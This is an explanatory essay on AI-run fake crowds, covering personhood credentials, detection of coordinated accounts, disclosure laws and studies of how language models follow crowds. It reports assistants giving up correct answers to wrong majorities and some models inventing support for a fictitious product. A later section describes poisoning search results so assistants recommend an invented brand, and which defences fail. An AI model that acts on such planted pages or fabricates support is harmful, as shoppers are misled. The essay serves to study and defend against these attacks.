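The first is enrolment. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government that offers one credential to everyone with a tax number. The issuer checks that she is a real person and that it hasn't given her a credential before. Part of the check relies on something she did offline, such as appearing in person for a passport. The issuer keeps as little information about her as it can, and her phone stores the credential.

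In the second stage, she uses the credential. Suppose a review site asks for proof of personhood. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a valid credential she hasn't used on that site, without revealing anything else. The site links her account to a pseudonym that works only there. If she applies again, the site can detect that the credential has already been used and refuse her. Another site would see a different pseudonym, so the two couldn't match her accounts through the credential even if they cooperated with the issuer.

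The site therefore learns that a trusted issuer believes this is a real person, and that she is within the account limit. It doesn't learn her name, whether she owns a purifier, whether she is honest, or who will write the reviews.

This last gap lets a verified person rent out an account. She proves her personhood when she signs up, then gives the login to an operator, whose AI does the posting. Her proof was genuine, but it doesn't cover what happens afterwards. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if sites let people use a credential without limit, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out.

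Limiting how many accounts each credential can open makes it expensive to rent many accounts. If there are five issuers and a site allows three accounts per credential, one person can supply at most 15. An operator who needs 4,000 personas to reverse a blind vote among 10,000 people then has to recruit at least 267 people who hold all five credentials. With one issuer and one account per credential, the operator would need 4,000 people. Sites can also ask for fresh proof from time to time, so the operator has to keep paying these people, and anyone whose rented account gets caught may lose their own right to post. These measures won't stop a well-funded government, but they bring back the cost of recruiting people, which AI had almost removed.

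A person could also attach her credential to an honest AI assistant that posts for her, so readers would know that someone is accountable for it. If she ran twenty assistants, the site could count them as one.

Adler and colleagues based the scheme on two things AI could not do in 2024: pass as a person offline and break modern cryptography. The second assumption is less safe now than it was then, so an issuer should be able to replace its algorithms quickly. The lead authors included staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, and OpenAI's chief executive co-founded the company behind World ID, a related system. The paper endorses no particular system.

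### A purchase as a costly signal

Shops already use a simpler check, a "verified purchase" mark showing that the reviewer's account bought the product. Economists call this a costly signal, one that is cheap for honest people to send but not for dishonest ones. The real owner pays nothing extra, since she was buying the purifier anyway, but a fake reviewer has to buy one just to review it.

The cost of faking a verified review depends on who is faking it. If the purifier sells for $150 and the shop keeps 15 percent, a rival who wants to post a verified complaint pays $150, less whatever the purifier fetches secondhand. A seller who buys his own purifier loses only the $22.50 commission, plus postage and tax. The mark therefore protects much better against fake complaints than against fake praise.

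Twenty-one early yeses can sway even buyers who think 90 percent of voices are fake. At $22.50 each, they cost about $470, which is a small advertising budget. Reversing a blind vote with 4,000 purchases would cost $90,000. For a $5 phone cable, the same 4,000 purchases would cost $3,000, so the mark is least useful for cheap products.

A verified purchase also proves only that a transaction took place. Sellers can refund buyers in return for praise, or ship something worthless to a stranger and review it in that person's name. And many opinions, such as those about a data centre or a vaccine, involve no purchase to verify.

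### Finding accounts that act together

Since AI personas needn't post alike, investigators have begun to combine weaker clues. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) uses a model to estimate whether each message is AI-written, then adds up the results by user, time and topic to find where suspicious messages cluster. In a test on streams of real posts with GPT-written messages added, the method recovered clear campaign patterns.

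Adding up flags across many posts makes even a poor detector reliable. Suppose a detector flags 70 percent of AI-written posts and 5 percent of human ones. A single flag doesn't prove much. But if a platform acted only on accounts with at least eight flags in 20 posts, it would catch 99.9 percent of AI accounts and wrongly accuse about three people in a million.

The second figure is too optimistic because it treats the detector's mistakes as independent. If someone's style sets off the detector once, it will probably do so again. An owner with poor English who has an AI tidy every post could have all 20 posts flagged. A detector of AI text can also flag real campaigners who use AI to write, so a flag doesn't show that an account is fake.

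Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. Nobody can check this finding as they could with planted campaigns, because there is no list of which campaigns in the election posts were artificial.

Reports from people can help detect bots. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 86 active human participants and 80 bots trained to spread opinions while avoiding a detector. Combining people's reports with the predictions of AI detectors worked better than using either alone.

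People's accuracy was poor and uneven. The study scored them from 0 to 1, where a high score requires catching most bots while accusing few humans. Native English speakers scored 0.52 and others 0.15. Participants aged 35 or over scored 0.57 and younger ones 0.34. Some of the groups were tiny, so the exact gaps are unreliable. Even so, a platform that acted on user reports alone would accuse many real people.

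False accusations do particular damage to real movements, which often look coordinated because their members do organize together. A court ruling or a factory fire can bring thousands of people online in an hour, many of them posting the same text from new accounts. Schroeder and colleagues consider it a serious challenge to distinguish such bursts from AI coordination, and they expect operators to train personas to imitate these bursts.

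Suppose a platform sees 1,000 sudden campaigns in a year and 50 are synthetic. A detector that catches 90 percent of the synthetic campaigns and wrongly flags 5 percent of the real ones will flag 45 synthetic campaigns and about 48 real ones. If the platform removes everything it flags, it will silence more real campaigns than synthetic ones. Opponents can then cite the removal as proof that the cause had no real supporters.

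A platform can reduce this harm by reporting what it has found. For example, it could say that 600 accounts posted the same text within an hour, which readers can use and the accounts' owners can answer. Calling the accounts fake would need much stronger evidence. The platform could also leave the posts up and count them separately while it investigates. Schroeder and colleagues suggest optional labels that would let users hide or rank lower the posts that probably come from a swarm. They warn that a swarm could corrupt any system that learns from users' feedback by approving its own posts and reporting its opponents'.

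### Estimating the fake share

A platform can estimate the share of fake voices without judging every account. It could draw a few hundred reviewers at random, investigate each one thoroughly and publish the result with its margin of error. If 120 of 400 turned out to be fake, the estimate would be 30 percent, give or take about 4.5 points. That margin covers only sampling error, and the estimate would still leave out any fakes that the investigation failed to detect.

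The platform would have to do this for each product, because a site-wide average wouldn't protect a shopper from the one purifier whose seller bought a thousand reviews.

Platforms have reasons not to publish estimates of fake accounts. These accounts add to the user numbers platforms show advertisers, and a seller could sue over a high estimate for its product. Adler and colleagues found no standard method for measuring AI-run accounts across platforms and called for independent audits. Researchers used to make their own estimates for Twitter, but in 2023 the company ended the free data access they relied on.

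### What the law requires

Lawmakers have concentrated on the first two disclosures. The table compares three laws.

| Law | Text written with AI | Account is not a person | Accounts act together | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, for some public-interest text; hidden marks more widely | Yes, when an AI system interacts directly with people | No | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission rule on reviews | No, but it bans fake reviews | No | Only certain insiders' ties to the business | No |
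| California's bot law | No | Yes, if the bot deceives people to make a sale or influence a vote | No | No |

Article 50 requires companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious, and to put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video. Companies that use the systems must disclose deepfakes, along with AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A fake purifier review would probably not count as public-interest text.

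The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The duties are so new that there is hardly any enforcement to judge them by.

Since October 2024, a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has prohibited businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, expressly including AI-generated reviews. It also bans buying and selling fake followers and views for commercial purposes. The rule comes closest to outlawing the synthetic crowd in the purifier example, but it doesn't cover a political campaign that isn't selling anything.

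In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations and cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write detailed reviews from very little input. The FTC seems more inclined to pursue businesses that post fake reviews than companies whose tools can write them.

California's 2019 law forbids using a bot to deceive someone in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. The law applies only to accounts whose posts are all or nearly all automated, so an operator who has a person approve each post may escape it. Platforms have no duty to look for such bots. The state's attorney general can enforce the law, but there appear to be no publicly known prosecutions.

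China goes further on the first disclosure. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, since September 2025 it has required visible labels and hidden marks on all AI-generated content, with penalties for removing them and for labelling human work as AI-made. But a reader who sees a hundred labelled posts still can't tell whether they have one author or a hundred. Adler and colleagues point out the same omission in American bot-disclosure laws and bills, which require people to disclose that they are using a bot, but not who is behind it.

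### Anonymity, exclusion and misuse

Some people can speak only if nobody can identify them. A worker who reports a dangerous product or a dissident under an authoritarian government might not trust any credential, however good its cryptography. Adler and colleagues reply that personhood credentials would reveal less than the checks sites already use, such as phone numbers and photographs of passports. They also fear that, without such credentials, sites overwhelmed by AI accounts will demand full identification. Their reply is fair where a site would otherwise ask for a passport, but weaker where people can now post with no check at all. A credential also does not stop sites from tracking people through their browsers.

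The objection that credentials exclude people is harder to answer. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may lose theirs. Making the credential optional doesn't fully protect them. If half of all reviewers are fake and 70 percent of the real ones verify themselves, the fake share among unverified accounts rises from half to 77 percent. A yes from a real person without a credential then carries 0.12 times the weight of a no, down from 0.32. People without credentials can still post, but informed readers will mostly ignore them. Fewer people would be left without a credential if issuers accepted several kinds of evidence, and sites can limit the harm by asking for credentials only where the number of people matters, such as in ratings and polls. A written account doesn't need a credential if it includes evidence that others can check.

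Whoever issues credentials can abuse them. A government could refuse them to its critics, or issue thousands of false ones to its propagandists, whose personas would carry a mark of authenticity. Several competing issuers and outside audits would make both abuses harder. A site could also publish its totals by issuer, so that a reader who sees that one government vouched for 9,000 of 10,000 supporters can decide how far to trust the total.

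## How AI assistants follow crowds and how they should report them

A shopper can skip the purifier reviews and ask an AI assistant, which searches the web and writes a short answer based on some of what people have posted. This protects her from a synthetic crowd only if the assistant judges crowds better than she does. Experiments from 2026 suggest that it often doesn't, because language models follow crowds too.

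### The Music Lab with language models as listeners

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Music Lab with 13 language models in place of the human visitors. The researchers created 12,960 agents from each model, 168,480 in all, and gave each an age, gender, country and favourite genres. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked exactly four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song.

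As in the original, each model's agents were split into separate worlds. One independent world had 1,440 agents. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each, who could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Of these 16, the eight weak-influence worlds listed the titles in random order, and the eight strong-influence worlds ranked them by recommendations.

Hashemi and colleagues measured herding by how far a world's recommendations departed from the independent ones:

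divergence = sum over all songs of p × log(p/q),

where p is a song's share of recommendations in the influence world and q is its share in the independent world. If the shares match, the divergence is zero. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

These ratios make the gap look larger than it is, because the measure grows roughly with the square of the shift. If two songs are equally popular when people choose alone, a 60–40 split gives a divergence of 0.02 and an 80–20 split gives 0.19, almost ten times as much, although the second split is only three times as far from even. A divergence nine times the human one therefore means a shift about three times as large. The differences between parallel worlds were also larger than the human ones, more than twice as large for models that answer without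 reasoning first but only modestly larger for models that reason.

More capable models herded less. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Across the 13 models, the correlation between divergence and a general index of ability was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second figure just missed statistical significance. Newer models are now more capable than all 13, so the best current assistants may herd less than these did.

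The table shows how closely a song's success tracked its appeal in the independent world, and how closely its later success tracked its success among the first 30 listeners. The figures are correlations, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| Listeners | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
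| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Copies of one model have similar tastes, so the first 30 would predict the rest fairly well even if none of them saw any counts. Similar tastes can't explain the results for Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, where a song's success was almost unrelated to its appeal.

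Popularity moved closer to appeal over time in nearly all the human worlds, but only in some of the models' worlds. In others it moved further away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. A model like GPT-5 had less room for improvement because its counts already matched appeal well, and longer runs might have brought more correction.

The comparison with people is loose, because the two experiments differed in six ways:

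- The models judged newly generated songs.
- They read lyrics instead of listening.
- They recommended songs instead of downloading them.
- They had to sample exactly four songs, while people could sample as many as they liked.
- They always saw a list, while people under weak influence saw a grid.
- One independent world served as the baseline for both levels of influence, while each human experiment had its own.

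Letting the agents sample 12 songs reduced the herding but left the main pattern in place. People tend to pick whatever is near the top of a list, and most of the models barely did. Under strong influence, position therefore probably explains more of the human herding than of the models', which may have hidden part of the gap between them.

### When other voices contradict a model

In the music market, an agent has little information beyond a title and a count. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested cases where the model already had the right answer. They let 23 models answer questions alone, then told each one that four other models had all given the same different answer. When the four were wrong, the models gave up 22.8 percent of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice exam and 71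 percent on short factual questions, such as those about dates. When only one other model gave a wrong answer, they gave up 11.2 percent of their correct exam answers.

Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. The exam answers that did not change when one voice gave a wrong answer were probably not guesses, but four wrong voices overturned 14.7 percent of them.

A model is sometimes right to defer to a group. If it can't recall a date, for example, it should give some weight to four others that agree on one. Hussain and Nielbo therefore also measured how often models accepted a correction when the group was right. Instructions to resist the group made models reject its answer more often whether the group was right or wrong. With the strongest published method, which asks the model to reflect before answering, models kept 7.9 points more of their correct exam answers but accepted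 15.3 points fewer of the useful corrections.

The one exception was asking the model to work through the problem step by step before answering. In subjects such as mathematics, where a model can derive the answer, it kept 7.2 points more of its correct answers and accepted corrections 9.6 points more often. The method brought no such gain when the answer depended on memory. Nobody can derive the quality of an air purifier, so an assistant would have to look up a test instead. Hussain and Nielbo expect such outside checks to work even better, but they have not tried them.

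Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, report that wrong groups mislead AI models more than right groups correct them. With six simulated voices, four small models abandoned 15.6 percent of their correct answers when the group was split and 62.9 percent when it was unanimously wrong. The share of wrong answers they corrected rose less, from 32.7 percent to 51.5 percent, when the group was unanimously right.

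This comparison is lopsided because the split group already favoured the right answer. Three of its six voices gave that answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so a unanimously right group had less to add. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, nearly always followed the group, abandoning 95.5 percent of its correct answers when the group was wrong and accepting 98.2 percent of the corrections when the group was right.

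How often a model conforms also depends on who it is told the majority are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that 12 models adopted a wrong majority's answer 13.3 percent of the time when the majority was unlabelled, and 17.4 percent when the prompt identified both the model and the majority as AI assistants. If deployed assistants behave the same way, labelling AI personas could make them slightly more persuasive to an assistant, the opposite of the label's purpose. Step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to an unlabelled majority and removed most of the effect of labels.

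Models conform even when they have nothing to learn from others. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had six models vote on matters such as whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. Four of the models sided with the others more often when the ballot was public than when it was anonymous. Five sided with the others more often when told that the vote would affect a later evaluation of them.

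An assistant may still lean towards a source it has been told is worthless. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered four-option questions after seeing the choice of a predictor described in the prompt as 25 percent accurate. That is no better than chance, so the choice should have made no difference, but both models moved substantially towards it, even when the prompt put the predictor's accuracy at zero. Telling an assistant what share of a crowd is fake may therefore not be enough to make it an informed follower.

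The best models do much better when the task is purely a calculation. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports about a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65 percent of the time, and the prompt stated the exact correlation between reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them that weight. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave them a weight of 2.64.

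The strongest assistants can work out how much weight posts deserve when they are told how the posts depend on each other, but on the open web nobody tells them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a claim about where evidence came from changes how much weight models give that evidence, even when nothing in the conversation confirms the claim.

### Text planted for assistants to read

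An operator can use a synthetic crowd to influence the assistant instead of the shopper. In March 2026, China Central Television exposed firms that post fake reviews to do this and could get major Chinese assistants to recommend a fake brand within hours.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, measured how well this works using saved search results, without planting anything on the real web. They took ten results for each of 225 products, replaced the main brand in the top three pages with an invented one, and asked 12 models for a recommendation. The models recommended the invented brand between 13.3 and 73.8 percent of the time, and 42.7 percent on average. The rate was highest for restaurants (81.7 percent) and lowest for phones and computers (22.8 percent), where the models had already learned about the real brands in training.

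A single altered page fooled the two most vulnerable models 27 percent of the time when it was the top result, but had hardly any effect lower down. An operator therefore needs one page at the top of the results more than many posts. More than half of the top results came from forums, blogs and other sites where anyone can write.

Recommending a brand that three leading pages praise is an understandable mistake, but some models also made up support that wasn't in the pages. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended a fictitious screen protector, whose name the operator had supplied, and added claims of their own, such as that technical communities often recommended it.

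Luo and Chen tried four defences:

| Defence | Effect on fake recommendations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to distrust unfamiliar brands and look for agreement between sources | Rose by 10.5 points on average | None measured |
| Keep only brands the model would have named without searching | Removed 95% | Lost 62–79% of real recommendations |
| Keep only brands that appear in at least four of the ten pages | Removed 90% | Lost 52–73% of real recommendations |
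| Show edited publications first and user-written pages last | Removed 17% | None measured |

Luo and Chen think the first defence backfired because it made models dwell on the planted name. It also had them value agreement, and the three altered pages agreed. The third defence also relies on agreement, so an operator with a fourth page would get past it.

### One answer that many people share

An assistant that repeats a mistake from a misleading post can spread it beyond the post's readers to everyone who asks. Its answer then becomes a shared signal, like the AI label on a news story. A crowd follows such a label from the start once it is as reliable as one ordinary user.

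A summary such as "reviews are mostly positive" also removes evidence that the posts may be fake. A careful reader who scrolls through 400 posts may notice that they all appeared in one week or repeat one phrase. The summary leaves out the few complaints too, which are the most informative posts when the fakes always praise the product.

AI assistants influence people's decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices about investing, giving, public policy and other matters. Talking to an AI beforehand brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, even though the AI mostly offered arguments for whatever the person already favoured. It also made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Shared advice is therefore often beneficial, but it could also lead people to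 converge on the same mistake.

The people who follow an assistant's advice later post their own opinions, which assistants then read. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, modelled this loop. Everyone starts with an independent estimate of some unknown number, and the best possible answer is the average of all the estimates. In each round, people and the AI update as follows:

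AI's new output = ρ × its old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

person's new belief = (1 − β) × average belief of those she listens to + β × AI's output

A high ρ means the AI updates slowly, and β is how much a person relies on the AI. The AI's weights describe how strongly each person is represented in its data.

Suppose everyone gives half of their attention to one famous reviewer and spreads the rest evenly over a large population. Without an AI, the reviewer's first estimate makes up half of what everyone ends up believing. If people also hear from an AI that weights everyone equally, with β = 0.2, the reviewer's share falls to 17 percent when the AI updates slowly (ρ = 0.9) but only to 41 percent when it updates quickly (ρ = 0.1). The slow AI reduces the share more because it keeps repeating what people thought before they heard the reviewer, whereas the fast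 one soon repeats opinions the reviewer has already influenced.

The AI helps at both speeds here because its weights happen to suit the population. Designers rarely know who listens to whom, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any range of weights would improve learning across many plausible networks. They prove that such weights exist if the AI updates slowly enough, but not if it updates too quickly. They also find that several AIs, each trained on people who know about one topic, reliably improve learning. Replacing them with one general AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

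The people in this model are honest and keep revising their beliefs, but personas never revise theirs. If personas supply even 1 percent of the AI's data and no new evidence arrives, everyone eventually adopts the personas' claim under the same equations. With β = 0.2, people get halfway there after about 420 rounds with the fast AI and 1,040 with the slow one. Slow updating only delays this, so preventing it depends on new experiences from real owners. Specialised AIs are easier to manipulate this way because an operator needs fewer personas to reach 1 percent of a smaller pool of data.

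### What an assistant should report

An assistant that passes on an apparent consensus should give the reader enough to judge it. When agreement is an important part of its answer, it should say

- what it counted and how it searched,
- how many of the sources appear to be independent,
- what each kind of source was in a position to know,
- whether anyone has verified the voices, and
- what evidence exists apart from the agreement.

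How the assistant searched matters because a search for "best air purifier recommendations" mostly finds praise. It also matters what a source could know. A thousand real owners can say whether the fan is loud, but hardly any of them can say how much fine dust the machine removes.

The last item matters most, because an operator can't weaken a laboratory measurement by adding personas. If the assistant finds no such evidence, it should tell the reader that the answer rests on what people say.

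Assistants should also distinguish popular opinion from expert consensus. If someone asks which songs people like, popular opinion is the answer. But whether data centres raise electricity bills doesn't depend on how many people think so, and posts are a poor way to measure that number. Experts can share mistakes too, especially when they all rely on one study. An assistant should therefore name the experts and say what they examined, as in "three groups analysed separate billing data and reached the same conclusion", rather than just say that "experts agree".

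Putting this list in the assistant's instructions probably won't be enough, because the instruction to be sceptical worked so badly. The assistant's developers could build some of the list into the search. Ordinary software can group posts that share wording or links, and the assistant can look for tests before it reads any opinions. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers make better decisions when an assistant reports a crowd this way.

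### An example with 400 posts

In a made-up example, a shopper asks an AI assistant whether an air purifier, the Corvane 2, is good enough for a living room of 28 square metres. The assistant finds 400 glowing posts from unverified accounts, about 300 of which repeat phrases from the seller's page. It also finds reviews by 12 verified buyers, of whom eight are satisfied and four are not, and three product tests. Two of the testers measured the purifier's airflow themselves, and the third copied the seller's figure.

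A poor answer would be:

> Yes, the Corvane 2 is an excellent choice. More than 400 users recommend it, product tests confirm its powerful performance, and owners love how quiet it is.

A better answer would be:

> It probably isn't suitable for a room that size. Two magazines measured its airflow at about 245 cubic metres an hour, which suits about 20 square metres. The seller claims 350, and a third test only repeats that figure. Of 12 verified buyers, eight are satisfied, but three say the fan became loud within three months. I gave little weight to about 400 enthusiastic posts because I can't tell who wrote them and most repeat the seller's wording.

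The poor answer treats each post as a user, the copied figure as a test result, and praise as evidence about something the posters probably never measured. The better one answers the shopper's question from the two measurements, so its conclusion would be the same with 4,000 posts or none.

It also doesn't call the posts fake, although their unanimity is suspicious. If 100 of them came from ordinary owners whose impressions are right 70 percent of the time, about 30 should have been unfavourable even if the purifier were good. Either the posts aren't from ordinary owners or the search returned only the favourable ones. The assistant can check the second possibility by searching for complaints.

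The assistant should give the 12 buyers more weight than the posts, but it shouldn't fully trust them, especially the eight who praise the purifier, because verified praise is easier to fake than a verified complaint.

### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. One of its themes is that models and users should seek the truth together. OpenAI says its models should help people make their own best decisions, be objective by default and avoid steering users with an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on a 2025 version, says the rules include not lying and presenting views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for models to follow instructions instead of their own view of what is good for society.

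Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, emphasises calibration more. It says Claude should be as confident as the evidence warrants, even when an official body disagrees, and should offer balanced perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It also notes that an AI that talks to so many people could influence society far more than any one person could.

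Both documents support the kind of answer the shopper should get. An assistant that presents 400 unverified posts as 400 users is neither objective nor calibrated. But neither document seems to explain how an assistant should tell a real consensus from an apparent one. A rule to present the full spectrum of opinion could even help the operator of a synthetic crowd, who can make a position look widely held. And since developers and users can override most of the Model Spec's guidelines, a shop may be able to have its own assistant promote its products.

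### Objections to reporting crowds this way

This practice could lead assistants to dismiss real people. Residents who complain about a factory have no receipts, and many of them will post the same text. An assistant that ignored everyone it couldn't verify would help the factory. Assistants should assess the residents' claims separately from their numbers. An assistant might say that about 600 accounts object, that it can't tell how many people this represents, and that 40 of the accounts posted dated photographs of the river. The photographs are evidence regardless of how many people run the accounts.

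Models can also go too far and discount voices that are independent. Shao and colleagues told models to count each source once, using only its earliest report. This rule gave the right answer when the reports from one source were copies, but it made the two strongest models' answers worse when the reports were independent, because the models threw away good evidence. An assistant should therefore look for signs of copying before it treats many voices as one, and say so if it can't tell whether they were copied.

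Mentioning both the tests and the posts could suggest that they are equal sides of a debate. An operator might want that, since a synthetic crowd can make a settled question look open. The assistant can avoid this by stating its conclusion first and explaining why the tests count for more than the posts. It doesn't have to mention every crowd it finds, but it should mention one the reader has probably seen, because she may otherwise think the assistant missed it.

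The assistant also risks false precision. With eight satisfied buyers and four dissatisfied ones, the probability under the cascade model that the purifier is good is 97 percent if each buyer's impression is right 70 percent of the time, but 84 percent if it is right 60 percent of the time. The reviews don't show which figure is correct, and both calculations assume that the buyers are independent. The assistant can state the counts as facts and describe independence in words, such as "most of these seem to come from one press release". A figure like "3.7 effective sources" would be mostly a guess, but readers could mistake it for a measurement.

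A wrong accusation from an assistant would do more damage than one from a single suspicious reader, because the assistant might repeat it to everyone who asks about a small business or a protest group. Like a platform, the assistant should report the pattern it found, and call a crowd "fake" only when a platform or court has established that it is. Even a true description can sound like an accusation, so the assistant should mention ordinary explanations when they are likely. For instance, the owners in a product's fan club may all have copied one person's review.

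The last problem is length. The better answer about the Corvane 2 is about three times as long as the poor one, and many people will read only its first sentence. That sentence has to give the conclusion and an honest level of confidence, as "probably not for a room that size" does. The assistant could shorten the rest to "two independent tests found its airflow too low, and I gave little weight to about 400 posts I couldn't verify", and give the details to anyone who asks. The right length also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Readers need the full account for a medicine or an election, but for a song the assistant can just say it seems to be popular.
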